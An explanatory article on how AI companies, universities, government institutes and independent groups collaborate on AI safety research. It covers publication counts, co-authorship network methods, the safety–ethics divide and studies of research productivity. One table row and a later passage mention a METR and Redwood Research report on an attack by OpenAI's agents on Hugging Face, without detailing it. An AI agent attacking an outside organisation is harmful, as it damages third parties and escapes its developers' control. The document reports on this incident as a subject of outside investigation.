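# Collaboration in AI safety research between AI companies, universities and independent groups

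## Who does AI safety research and what counts as working together

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems can fail or cause harm, and how to prevent this. Some researchers train models to follow their users' intentions. Others test whether a model could help someone build a weapon, try to understand how a model works internally, or monitor systems already in use. The companies that build AI do some of this research. Universities, government institutes and small non-profit groups do much of the rest, and people from these organisations often work on the same project. Judging what such projects achieve is difficult because neither "AI safety research" nor "working together" has a settled meaning.

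### What the term covers

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, deliberately defines AI safety research broadly, as research that aims to make AI systems do their intended job with few harmful side effects once they operate in the real world. The definition includes research on resistance to malicious inputs, explainability, alignment with human values, undesired bias, and the monitoring and control of AI systems. It excludes moral arguments about what fairness is, most work on privacy, and research agendas.

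Other definitions are much narrower. Delaney and Guest (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, reviewed only technical work on building systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale misuse or accident risks. A study of gender bias in a hiring tool would count as AI safety research under ETO's definition but probably not under theirs. There is some hostility behind the difference. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, describe tensions between an "AI safety" camp and an "AI ethics" camp, with attitudes ranging from open confrontation to attempts at bridging. Official documents tend to take the broad view. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of research priorities with many contributors, has chapters on risk assessment, building trustworthy systems, control and the resilience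 of society at large. Any figure for the size of the field is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

### Four kinds of organisation

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. These labs have much of what a safety researcher could want. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) lists information that only the companies can see: logs of how people use a model, reports of safety incidents, the data and methods that shaped the model's behaviour, and the results of internal tests. The labs also have the computing power, and they pay well. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median salary of American professors in economics, philosophy or political science, according to *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim,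 2026).

Researchers at AI labs cannot share their results freely. A finding that makes a product look dangerous can cost sales or invite regulation, and a finding that explains how a model works can help a rival. Some employment contracts restrict researchers further. In autumn 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind in Britain protested against a clause that barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, as IBTimes UK reported in *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag*. A Google executive then told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. Labs still publish a good deal of safety work, presumably in part to attract staff and to reassure customers and regulators.

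Universities have roughly the opposite mix. Academic careers depend on publication, and a professor does not normally need an employer's approval to publish an awkward result. But universities are short of machines and data. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a "compute divide", in which a few firms and elite institutions hold most of the access to frontier models and computing power, while researchers at poorer universities often have to use free versions or older models. Professors also have to teach. Strauss and colleagues write that when a company does offer academics a partnership, the access is typically narrow and the company wants to approve what they publish. Some of the best-placed academics also leave. Hashim lists several economists and philosophers who moved to Anthropic or Google DeepMind in the first half of 2026.

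A government institute is a state body that tests or studies advanced AI. The two best known are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Bloomberg, in *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, calls AISI the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. AISI also has full-time staff and often gets access to models before their public release. But companies grant that access voluntarily, and politics can interrupt it. Mint reported in *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* that AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, but that Anthropic did not provide its Claude Mythos 5.1. The White House has asked both companies to withhold their newest models from AISI until American officials have tested them. These institutes also work for their governments first, so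 they can report findings to ministers without publishing them in a journal.

Independent groups are non-profit organisations, small teams and single researchers outside the labs, universities and government. Examples include METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and Redwood Research. Such groups can put all their staff time into safety and have no product to protect, and their published work is most of what they can show funders. They also have no frontier models of their own. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that outsiders' access still depends on the developer's discretion, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) adds that outside evaluators typically get limited technical information and limited time. Their freedom to publish is also limited.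 Reuters, in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, described a contract that requires evaluators to get the company's consent before publishing confidential information.

Each kind of organisation lacks something that another has, which is the basic reason for joint work. These differences also cause distrust. In the expert interviews for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), several participants doubted the rigour and neutrality of industry research, while one suspected the AI safety community of prejudice against research from traditional academia.

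### The size of the field and its leading producers

The broadest count of the field is ETO's Research Almanac, an online dashboard whose current edition covers public, English-language articles from 2019 to 2024. ETO counts 11,829 AI safety articles with at least one author at an American organisation. This is 21% of the world total, which implies roughly 56,000 articles worldwide. Chinese organisations appear on 6,772 articles, or 12%. Over the period, Chinese output grew by 365% and American output by 66%. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, written for the 2018–2023 edition, put safety at about 2% of all AI research.

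These are estimates, because ETO's staff labelled only a sample of articles by hand. A machine-learning model trained to imitate their judgement sorted the rest, with some false positives. ETO's *Documentation* also explains that every organisation named on an article receives one full credit for it, however many of the authors work there.

The leading organisations rank differently by total articles than by highly cited articles, which ETO defines as the most-cited 10% of each year's articles. The table shows the eight organisations in the top ten on both counts. The last column divides one count by the other.

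| Organisation | All articles, 2019–2024 (rank) | Highly cited articles (rank) | Highly cited share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | 646 (1) | 126 (2) | 20% |
| Tsinghua University | 588 (2) | 145 (1) | 25% |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | 494 (3) | 83 (8) | 17% |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | 452 (4) | 86 (joint 6) | 19% |
| Stanford University | 445 (5) | 93 (4) | 21% |
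| University of California, Berkeley | 412 (6) | 87 (5) | 21% |
| Google | 363 (7) | 119 (3) | 33% |
| Microsoft | 326 (10) | 86 (joint 6) | 26% |

Google rises from seventh to third, and Tsinghua overtakes Carnegie Mellon. Georgia Tech and the Technical University of Munich, eighth and ninth by volume, drop out of the top ten, and Nanyang Technological University and the University of Washington take their places. A third of Google's safety articles are highly cited, compared with a fifth of Carnegie Mellon's.

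Changes between editions are not reliable evidence of a trend, because ETO has rebuilt the underlying database. Google led on highly cited articles in the edition summarised in ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*. In the next edition, which covers 2018–2023, Carnegie Mellon led on highly cited articles and Google on total articles. The American share of all safety articles fell from 40% to 30% to 21% over the three editions. Some of these changes may be real, but ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* reports millions of added or corrected affiliations, some of which lowered publication counts, and the removal of a commercial source that had supplied about 7% of the publications.

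Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is among ETO's ten most productive companies, which is a more serious problem for anyone interested in frontier labs. Robert Bosch, the German engineering firm, is eighth with 93 articles. The two labs may be missing partly because they publish much of their research on their own websites. When Strauss and colleagues searched OpenAlex, a large open database of scholarly work, they found no Anthropic papers and had to collect them from the company's site.

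Their own dataset, built this way, covers generative AI research from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies and six American universities. The universities produced 795 safety and reliability papers and the companies 383, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for this work than any single university. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and pre-release testing, while only the academics still worked on ethics and bias.

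### Forms of joint work

Collaboration in AI safety takes several forms, and many of them leave little mark in a publication database.

| Form | Example | Trace in lists of authors |
|---|---|---|
| Joint paper | METR and Redwood Research wrote a report on the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | Yes |
| Shared post | Samuel Bowman worked at Anthropic while on leave from his professorship at New York University | Only if the author gives both employers |
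| Mentoring programme | MATS pairs newcomers to the field with mentors from labs, universities and independent groups | Only if the mentor signs the paper |
| Outside testing of a lab's model | AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it | Often none |
| Testing between rivals | In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI ran safety tests on each other's models | None: each company published its own results |
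| Pooled funding | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, with philanthropic donors, launched the AI Safety Fund in 2023 | At most a line in the acknowledgements |
| Many-author position paper | The *Singapore Consensus 2026* sets out common research priorities | A long list of names at once |

Most statistics on scientific collaboration are based on the first row, because databases record who co-authored papers with whom. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) finds that academics and company researchers co-author AI preprints at only about a third to a half of the rate expected if they chose co-authors at random. This figure covers all AI research, not just safety research, and leaves out joint work that didn't lead to a joint paper.

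Co-authorship records can miss substantial collaboration between a frontier lab and independent groups, as with the Hugging Face report. According to Reuters, the investigators from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI gave them transcripts, redacted non-public information from the report, and sent comments that led them to change its structure, emphasis and tone. A map of co-authorship would link METR and Redwood to each other but neither of them to OpenAI. Testing under contract can leave even less trace if the results appear only in a company's own documentation or in a confidential memo.

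The opposite error, in which an author list suggests more collaboration than took place, is also common. More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence with an advisory panel nominated by 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU. If a database lists 100 people as coauthors of one document, it records 4,950 pairs of collaborators, most of whom may never have communicated with each other. Contributors to such a document do not necessarily agree with it either, and the report carries a notice that it does not necessarily represent the views of any individual in its writing or advisory groups. On smaller papers, too, a listed author may have spent a year on experiments or an hour on comments, and the author list rarely shows which.

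Affiliations also mislead in less obvious ways. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* has four authors, all from one project at the Social Science Research Council, a non-profit body. One of them also has a post at University College London and another at the publisher O'Reilly Media, so a count by affiliation would classify one team's paper as a collaboration between a non-profit, a university and a company. Researchers also change employers. The March 2026 paper on the safety and ethics camps lists Kasirzadeh at Carnegie Mellon, but by late June Hashim was reporting her departure for Google DeepMind. ETO sensibly keeps each article under the organisation printed on it. Under this rule, though, a researcher can take ideas and contacts from a university to a lab without producing any cross-sector paper, meaning one whose authors come from at least two of the four kinds of organisation.

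### Output, influence and trustworthiness

Advocates of joint work often say that it "makes research better", which could mean any of three things.

It could mean that joint work produces more papers, tests or usable tools from the same people and money. Sharing equipment and skills should help, while meetings, contracts and legal review reduce the gain.

It could mean that other people make more use of the results. Some of this influence can be measured in citations, but some is harder to see, such as when a lab changes how it trains a model after reading a paper. In the figures from Strauss and colleagues, the universities published twice as many safety papers as the companies, but the leading labs collected far more citations. Citations don't prove quality, since researchers may cite a lab's paper only for lack of any other account of a widely used model.

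Working with a lab seems to give readers reasons both to trust safety findings more and to trust them less. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* argues that deeper access makes outside tests more rigorous and reduces false negatives, where a test misses a real danger. Strauss and colleagues write that independent checks on a company's safety claims are close to impossible without access. But outsiders who need a lab's permission have a reason to stay on good terms with it. METR and Redwood stood by their findings on the Hugging Face attack and praised the access they eventually got. They also acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting outside evaluators after serious incidents had shaped some of their decisions in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

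Publication databases can give at least a rough measure of output and influence. Judging whether the research is trustworthy requires repeating it, or at least finding out who chose the methods and who had final approval of the text, which the databases do not record.

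## Counting joint work and mapping who works with whom

Researchers also use publication databases to map who works with whom, usually as a co-authorship network. Each point is a researcher or an organisation, and a line joins two points if they have written a paper together. People who have mapped AI safety this way have concluded that frontier labs do little work with outsiders and that a small number of individuals connect the field. These conclusions depend heavily on choices the analyst makes between collecting the papers and drawing the map.

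### Choosing the papers

No register of AI safety papers exists, so anyone counting them has to decide which papers to include. ETO's trained classifier finds tens of thousands. *Global trends and governance insights in AI safety* (Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan, 2025) reports an average of 3.55 authors per paper in its search of Scopus, a commercial database of scholarly literature. A hand-picked collection of 200 well-known safety papers has 1,815 different authors, which means at least nine per paper on average. A paper with nine authors has 36 pairs of co-authors, compared with six for a paper with four authors. A map of the hand-picked papers will therefore look much denser than a map of the Scopus papers, even if the researchers in both collections behave in the same way.

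Counts of joint work depend heavily on whether they include preprints, which authors post online before or instead of peer review, because frontier labs publish much of their safety work outside journals and conferences. Including preprints adds unreviewed papers and can count a paper twice if it later appears in conference proceedings, but a collection restricted to proceedings will probably contain too little of the labs' work.

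Even conference papers can be hard to collect. Yamauchi and Katsurai (2025), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, found that the standard databases omitted or garbled papers from AAAI and IJCAI, two leading AI conferences, so they extracted author details from 20,549 downloaded PDFs instead. They found 1,919 papers with both a company and an academic affiliation, about 9% of what the two conferences published from 2010 to 2023. In *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, which covers AI preprints from 2021 to 2025, the monthly share was usually between 15% and 25%. The choice of papers can therefore change the figure considerably, though this gap doesn't prove that preprints are more collaborative, because the periods differ.

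The length of the period a map covers also affects who appears connected. Newman's *Who is the best connected scientist?* maps physicists, biomedical researchers and computer scientists over only five years, partly because people enter and leave a profession. A ten-year map of AI safety research can connect two researchers through someone who wrote with one of them in 2016, left the field, and returned to write with the other in 2025.

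### Names and affiliations

The next step is to work out which names belong to the same person. Newman counted 1.09 million authors in MEDLINE, a database of biomedical research, when he identified people by surname and first initial, and 1.52 million when he used all their initials. The first method merges different people with similar names, and the second splits people who sign inconsistently, so the true number lies between the two. Wrongly merged names are especially misleading in a network, because two researchers called J. Li, one at a lab and one at a university, become a single person who appears to connect the two sectors.

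Organisations appear under even more names than people do. Yamauchi and Katsurai extracted 25,581 different affiliation strings from their PDFs and used software to match 22,408 of them to 2,648 organisations in a public register. They used three automatic methods to classify the remaining 3,173 as companies or academic institutions, and four people looked up the organisation when the methods gave different results. The manual work took about 35 hours.

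Independent groups are also hard to classify. Yamauchi and Katsurai treat only organisations registered as companies as industry, so they would count a non-profit like Redwood Research with the universities. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* used a language model to classify affiliations, and when an affiliation was unclear, the model could treat an email address ending in .ai or .io as a sign of a company. The same non-profit could therefore be academic in one dataset and industrial in the other. This hardly matters for AI research as a whole, where such groups are rare, but in AI safety it could move a noticeable part of the field from one sector to the other. A study of cross-sector work in AI safety needs a separate category for independent groups.

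Many papers have no usable affiliation. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* could not classify 16,462 of the 44,832 preprints from 2025. A hand check of 50 of these found 15 with authors from both a university and a company. Applying that share to all the unclassified preprints added nearly 5,000 joint papers to the 7,441 already identified, so two-fifths of the corrected total for that year is extrapolated from a sample of only 50.

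### Full and fractional counting

When a lab, a university and an independent group publish a paper together, full counting gives each of them one credit, while fractional counting gives each a third. The full count shows how many papers an organisation took part in, and the fractional count is a rough guide to how much of the output was its own. Organisations whose staff often appear among many co-authors rank higher under full counting, which ETO uses for its rankings. Calculating both is useful for studying collaboration, because an organisation with a high full count and a low fractional count does most of its published work with others.

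The same choice arises for the links between authors. With full counting, every pair of co-authors on a paper gets a link of weight one. A paper with n authors contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of links grows roughly with the square of the team. Newman thought this unrealistic, because people on a very large paper know each other less well and some may never have met. He assumed that a scientist divides their time equally among the n − 1 co-authors on a paper, and therefore gave each link a weight of 1/(n − 1). For two people who have written several papers together, he added the weights up:

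w = Σ 1/(nₖ − 1)

where the sum runs over their joint papers and nₖ is the number of authors on paper k. If two people have written three papers together, with four, two and three authors, the link between them has a weight of 1/3 + 1 + 1/2 = 11/6. A convenient consequence is that the weights of all of one author's links add up to the number of papers that the author has written with others. Perianes-Rodriguez, Waltman and van Eck (2016), in *Constructing bibliometric networks*, call the same method fractional counting and confirm that it is equivalent to Newman's.

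The study of 200 safety papers mentioned above uses a different weight, 1/√(n − 1), and attributes it to Newman, whose formula has no square root. The table shows the difference for papers with three and 40 authors.

| Weight of each link | Total for a 3-author paper | Total for a 40-author paper | Large paper relative to small |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (full counting) | 3 | 780 | 260 times |
| 1/√(n − 1) | 2.1 | 125 | 59 times |
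| 1/(n − 1) (Newman) | 1.5 | 20 | 13 times |

Newman's weight gives every author a total of one from each paper, so the large paper counts for more only because it has more authors. With the square root, each author on the 40-author paper gets about 6.2 and each author on the three-author paper gets 1.4. The square root is an acceptable compromise, but it leaves large papers with far more influence on the map than Newman intended.

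Perianes-Rodriguez and colleagues showed how much the choice of counting method can matter. They took 1.28 million papers published in 2014 by 750 universities and drew the co-authorship network twice. With full counting, almost all the universities outside Asia formed one large group, and national borders seemed to play little part. With fractional counting, the universities separated clearly by country. Most of the difference came from 702 papers with more than 20 universities each. These were 0.05% of the papers, but removing them from the full count removed 62% of the links. AI safety also has papers like these, such as consensus statements and research agendas with dozens of signatories.

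### Centrality, homophily and chance

Once the links are in place, the analyst can measure who is central. The simplest measure is degree, the number of other points a point is linked to. Eigenvector centrality also depends on how well connected those neighbours are. Betweenness centrality counts how often a point lies on the shortest paths between other points, and analysts often use it to identify people who carry ideas between groups.

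An author with only one paper in the collection always has a betweenness score of zero, because that author's co-authors are already linked to each other through the same paper and no shortest path needs to pass through the author. Most of the shortest paths normally pass through a few people. Among the physicists in Newman's study, on average 64% of the shortest paths from other scientists to a given author passed through just one of that author's collaborators.

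Homophily is the share of links that join members of the same category, for example two university researchers. A high share can arise by chance. If 90% of authors worked at universities and everyone chose partners at random, 82% of the links would join people from the same sector. Analysts therefore compare the real network with a null model, an artificial version in which chance decides the feature under study. They can shuffle the sector labels among authors while keeping the links, or rewire the links at random while keeping each author's label and number of links.

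*Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* uses a third kind of null model, which keeps the number of authors on each paper but draws them at random from a pool of academic and company researchers. If the pool is 70% academic and 30% industrial, close to the mix in the data, 42% of two-author papers and 83% of five-author papers would be cross-sector by chance. The expected share rises as teams grow, and the actual share has not kept up. The index, which is the actual share divided by the expected one, therefore stayed far below 1 even though the number of joint papers rose every year.

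The null model also determines what counts as separation. The random draw here does not account for people's tendency to write papers with colleagues in their own organisation. A paper by two researchers in the same university department therefore counts as evidence that academia avoids industry, even though neither may object to working with a company. Comparing only papers from at least two organisations would show whether researchers avoid the other sector when they work with people outside their own organisation.

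### A map of 200 safety papers

Two social science doctoral students at Columbia University have applied these methods to AI safety. They collected 200 papers from 2015 to 2025 to capture what people in the field regard as its core literature. They started from landmark papers, added others found through social media, online forums and searches for prominent researchers, and then checked the list against expert reading lists. The 1,815 authors came from 363 institutions, and over 95% of them belonged to one connected network.

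The three institutions that produced the most of these papers were Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But they ranked well below the leading universities in eigenvector centrality, and the students concluded that the labs remain surprisingly insular. Authors with several affiliations across their papers were fewer than 10% of the total but over 60% of those above the 75th percentile by betweenness. Most of these people had moved between sectors in mid-career. The students describe a "trading zone" in which sectors exchange knowledge, money and computing power without giving up their independence.

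The figures for authors with several affiliations look inconsistent. A quarter of the 1,815 authors is about 454 people, and 60% of those is about 272, but fewer than 10% of all 1,815 is at most 181. A likely explanation is that more than three-quarters of the authors have a betweenness of exactly zero. The 75th percentile would then be zero, and the group above it would contain only the authors with nonzero betweenness, well under a quarter of the network.

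If so, the comparison is largely between people with several papers in the collection and people with one. An author needs at least two papers to have any betweenness, and normally needs at least two to show different affiliations. The students report that the pattern holds at other thresholds, but the problem remains because authors with more papers have more chances both to connect different groups and to change employer. A better test would compare authors with the same number of papers, say five each, and see whether those who had changed sector still lay on more of the paths. People who move between labs and universities may well keep the field connected, but we can't tell from these figures.

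The finding about the labs has a sounder basis, because a paper written entirely inside a lab creates no link to any other institution. A lab with many papers and few strong links must be doing much of its work alone, or with partners who are themselves poorly connected. The high rank of the universities is more doubtful. The students weighted the link between two institutions on a paper by multiplying the number of authors from each, adding one and taking the natural logarithm. Ten authors split equally between two institutions give a link of 3.3, and a nine-to-one split gives 2.3. The formula sensibly gives more weight to closer contact, but it does not reduce the weight when a paper has many institutions. A position paper with 30 authors from 30 institutions creates 435 links with a total weight of about 300, as much as some 90 papers by two institutions with five authors each. If most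 signatories to such papers come from universities, a few papers could put universities at the centre of the map.

The choice of papers may have the same effect. One reader pointed out that MATS, the mentoring programme, lists about 185 papers it contributed to, nearly as many as the whole collection. Participants in such programmes may give their university as their affiliation even when the mentor and the money came from elsewhere, and the students accepted that this could exaggerate the role of universities. They published the maps as a draft, asked for corrections and promised to publish revised versions, so the present figures are best treated as provisional.

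### The divide between safety and ethics

The most detailed network study of the field divides researchers by outlook rather than employer. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how separately the safety and ethics camps work. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, excluding preprints. They searched for 114 keywords typical of safety research and 102 typical of ethics research, then used a language model to discard irrelevant papers, leaving 6,442.

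They labelled a paper pure safety if all the keywords found in it came from the safety list, pure ethics if all came from the ethics list, and mixed otherwise. They labelled each author in the same way, based on that author's papers. They dropped everyone with only one paper because the network would otherwise have been too sparse to analyse, which left 4,564 of 20,690 authors.

Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of links in this network join members of the same camp. The share is 73.5% among links involving a safety author and 68.2% among links involving an ethics author. The overall share is higher than both because a link between the camps counts in both groups' totals but only once in the overall total. For every 100 links between the camps, the two group shares imply about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics, which makes the overall share 491 out of 591, or 83.1%.

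With camps of this size, random links would stay within a camp about half the time, so 83.1% is a large excess. Part of the excess comes from how Roytburg and Miller labelled authors. A pure safety author's papers contain only safety keywords, including any papers written with colleagues. Each of those colleagues therefore has at least one safety paper and cannot be a pure ethics author, so a link between a pure safety author and a pure ethics author cannot exist. Since the measured homophily is below 100%, Roytburg and Miller must have placed at least some mixed authors in one camp or the other. They do not explain how, although mixed authors make up 51% of the network.

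Writing a paper together also makes coauthors' labels more similar, because the paper counts towards each person's label. The effect is strongest for people with only two or three papers. Shuffling the labels removes this effect, so a field would show more homophily than its shuffled version even if people chose coauthors without regard to camp.

Their other network avoids this problem. Its points are papers, and two papers are linked if they share an author. A researcher can write one safety paper and one ethics paper, so the definitions don't force the camps apart. In this network, 71.2% of links stay within a camp, while chance would again give about half. The separation is still clear, and 71.2% is probably a fairer estimate of its size than the more widely quoted 83.1%.

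Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between the camps is fragile because it depends on very few people. The 1% of authors with the most links, about 46 people, were on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors. Roytburg and Miller repeated the calculation on networks with shuffled labels and on networks with rewired links.

| Network | Cross-camp paths through the top 1% of authors | Through the top 5% |
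|---|---|---|
| Actual network | 58.0% | 88.1% |
| Labels shuffled | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Links rewired | 38.3% | 77.0% |

With shuffled labels, the "camps" are two random groups of people, and the top 1% still carry 52.9% of the paths between them. Only about five percentage points of the concentration are therefore related to safety and ethics. The lower figure for the rewired networks suggests that much of the rest comes from co-authors clustering in groups, whatever their outlook. The five-point difference is statistically significant, but it gives little support to the idea that a few brokers hold two hostile camps together, because they would be about as important to almost any division of these authors.

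The same goes for the experiment in which Roytburg and Miller removed the best-connected authors. When they removed 50, the share of paths through the top 1% fell from 58.0% to 13.2%, but with shuffled labels it fell to 14.1%. When they removed 100, the share fell to zero in the actual network and in both kinds of artificial network.

A third measure shows a real but modest distance between safety and ethics authors. Within five co-authorship steps, 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics author can reach each other, compared with an expected 21.5% if the labels were assigned at random. The figure is 23.6% for pairs of safety authors and 15.0% for pairs of ethics authors, so ethics researchers are, if anything, less connected to each other than to safety researchers. At seven steps, the difference between cross-camp pairs and the average for same-camp pairs is no longer statistically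 significant.

In the abstract of the version published in July 2026, Roytburg and Miller (2026) still report that over 80% of collaboration is within camps and still call work across the divide "structurally fragile", but they no longer mention that removing a few people or papers would greatly increase the segregation.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh provide a check that doesn't depend on co-authorship, since they studied the content of papers. A revised version of their study covers 3,555 papers. The 1,775 ethics papers are the complete proceedings of the two main AI ethics conferences. The 1,780 safety papers include preprints from the websites of 35 labs and individual researchers, which fills part of the gap left by Roytburg and Miller. They used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, to read each paper and score how far it engaged with the other field's positions and how far it combined the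 concerns of both.

The model classified 95.4% of the papers as "disengagement". It classified 60% of the safety papers and 75% of the ethics papers as never referring to the other field. Only 59 papers both engaged seriously with the other field and built on it, while 32 mainly attacked it. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to be in this hostile group, but only 1.5% of them were.

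Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but the scores behind the 95.4% figure cannot show whether an omission was deliberate. A technical paper on making image recognition more robust would be counted as disengaged even if fairness was simply not relevant to its subject. The figure also lacks a baseline. Specialists in most fields ignore most neighbouring fields, so it is hard to judge whether 95.4% is high without knowing how often, say, computer vision papers discuss the positions of linguists.

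The scoring is moderately reliable. On a set of 272 papers, agreement between the human and machine scores was initially 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their scores, so the higher figures are not fully independent of the model.

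The comparison found that both fields work on explaining how models reach decisions, improving benchmarks, and learning human values and preferences. Among papers that engage with the other field, the most direct overlap is in aligning AI with human values. Technical work on robustness is rare among these papers. It appears in none of the 59 that built on both fields, compared with 20% of the papers that didn't engage with the other field.

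### Findings in other collections of papers

The separation between safety and ethics research is the best supported of these findings because it appears both in conference papers, whether the links are between authors or between papers, and in the texts of a second collection that includes preprints. The two collections overlap, however, as both include the main ethics conferences. The size of the separation is uncertain because each study separated the two camps differently.

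Evidence from outside the 200 papers also suggests that the frontier labs are insular, but only indirectly. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* found a shortage of papers written jointly by universities and companies in language research, machine learning and human–computer interaction, with an upward trend only in the last. However, the study covers AI preprints in general, and its "industry" category includes thousands of firms that have nothing to do with frontier models.

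One result from the 200-paper map seems to contradict this. The students calculated an assortativity of 0.087 between institutions, on a scale where 1 would mean that institutions linked only to others of their own kind and 0 that the kind made no difference. This suggests that companies, universities and non-profits mix almost freely. The two results could both be right, because a map of institutions leaves out papers written inside one institution, while the index for preprints counts every such paper as a failure to mix. Labs may do most of their work in-house and still be fairly open about whom they work with outside. If so, someone at a university who wants to work with a lab would be held back more by a shortage of joint projects than by prejudice against academics.

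In every network here, including that of physicists in the 1990s, a few people account for most of the connections. This is probably true of co-authorship in general, so it isn't evidence that AI safety is unusual. It might still matter to a funder, since the departure of a few well-connected people could lengthen the paths between many others.

Findings about countries differ more between datasets than the other findings do. Azmi and colleagues name the United States and the United Kingdom as the main contributors and find the strongest co-authorship links between those two and Germany. In ETO's much larger collection, Chinese organisations are among the leading producers. A broad definition of safety includes a large Chinese literature that a narrower search can miss, so any conclusion about international collaboration depends on the definition used.

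The finding that universities are central has the weakest support, because it comes from one hand-picked collection and a weighting that favours papers with many institutions. The list of 200 papers is public, so anyone could repeat the calculation with fractional weights for institutions and with the mentoring programmes' papers added.

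## Judging whether joint work produces more

Suppose four researchers write all their papers together and publish ten a year. Full counting gives each of them ten papers, and fractional counting gives each 2.5. Another researcher works alone and publishes four papers a year, which count as four under either method. Each joint author has a much longer publication list, but four people working alone at the solo researcher's rate would publish sixteen papers a year between them.

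| | Papers on each person's list | Fractional credit per person | Papers from all four people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four people who always write together | 10 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Four people who always write alone | 4 | 4 | 16 |

Researchers can use the full count to estimate how many papers they will have their name on, and funders can use the fractional count to estimate how much research the same people produce with their time. The fractional count assumes that all authors contributed equally and that all papers are worth the same, but ten joint papers could well be more valuable than sixteen solo ones. It also has to cover everything the researchers published in the period, because if the four spent only half the year on their joint papers, they may have produced other work in the other half.

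The best-known studies that compare the two counts cover other sciences, and their data end in 2011 or earlier. They give some idea of what to expect in AI safety, but their percentages are not estimates for that field.

### What happens when researchers share the credit

In *Scientific teams and institutional collaborations*, Adams, Black and colleagues (2005) analysed 2.4 million papers that 110 leading American universities published between 1981 and 1999. They compared departments in the same field, such as chemistry, across universities, and gave each department only a fraction of any paper it shared with outsiders. Initially, doubling the number of authors per paper was associated with about 6% fewer papers. Adams and colleagues consider this result spurious, because larger teams include more outsiders, who take part of the credit. When they counted only the authors inside the department,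 a doubling was associated with about 22% more papers.

The 22% figure has the same weakness in reverse. A department gets half a credit if two of a paper's four authors work there and three-quarters if three do, so adding authors from the department automatically raises its score. The method also doesn't divide the credit among colleagues. Four chemists in one department who write a paper together earn it one whole credit, the same as one chemist writing alone. The figures therefore measure how much departments publish, and are weak evidence of how much each researcher does.

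Among departments with teams of similar size, those with a larger share of co-authors at other leading universities published fewer papers, but the share of co-authors at companies made no statistically detectable difference.

*The impact of research collaboration on scientific productivity* (Lee and Bozeman, 2005) used the CVs and survey answers of 443 academic scientists to compare individuals' output. Scientists with more collaborators published significantly more journal papers. But when Lee and Bozeman divided the credit for each paper by its number of authors, the number of collaborators no longer predicted output. The longer publication lists are therefore not evidence of extra research, though this doesn't prove that collaboration had no effect.

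A comparison between people can still mislead, because those who collaborate a lot may differ in other ways from those who don't. In *Exploring Tradeoffs in the Organization of Scientific Work*, Bikard, Murray and Gans (2013) partly avoided this problem by comparing each scientist with themselves. They followed 661 faculty members in seven science and engineering departments at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from 1976 to 2006 to see what changed in years when a professor's papers had more authors than usual. They adjusted for career stage and for changes in each department over time.

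The average professor signed 3.5 papers a year, or 1.1 by fractional counting, which divides credit for each paper among its authors. Raising the average number of authors on a professor's papers by one made no significant difference to how many papers they signed, but it lowered their fractional output by about 7%. Moving from solo work to working with one other person lowered it by more than 15%. Two professors who would each have written four papers alone would therefore write fewer than seven together, though both could list all of them on their CVs. Professors who coauthored signed more papers than those who worked alone, as long as their papers averaged fewer than five authors.

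Joint work may still benefit science despite the lower fractional paper count, because other researchers cited the joint papers more. But the lower count is a good reason to distrust any programme that reports only the number of papers its members signed.

The MIT figures have two limitations. The data cover 5,964 years of individual careers, and professors published only solo papers in just 157 of them, so the comparison with working alone rests on an unusual 2.6% of the sample. Comparing people with themselves also doesn't control for differences between projects. If a professor takes on a hard problem that needs four people, output may fall that year because of the problem's difficulty rather than the collaboration. Bikard and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule this out without an experiment.

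### Separating collaboration from selection

Selection effects can distort these comparisons in either direction. Able people may attract more partners, which would make joint work look more productive than it is. But researchers may also join other people's projects when they are short of ideas and keep their best ideas for themselves, which would make joint work look less productive than it is.

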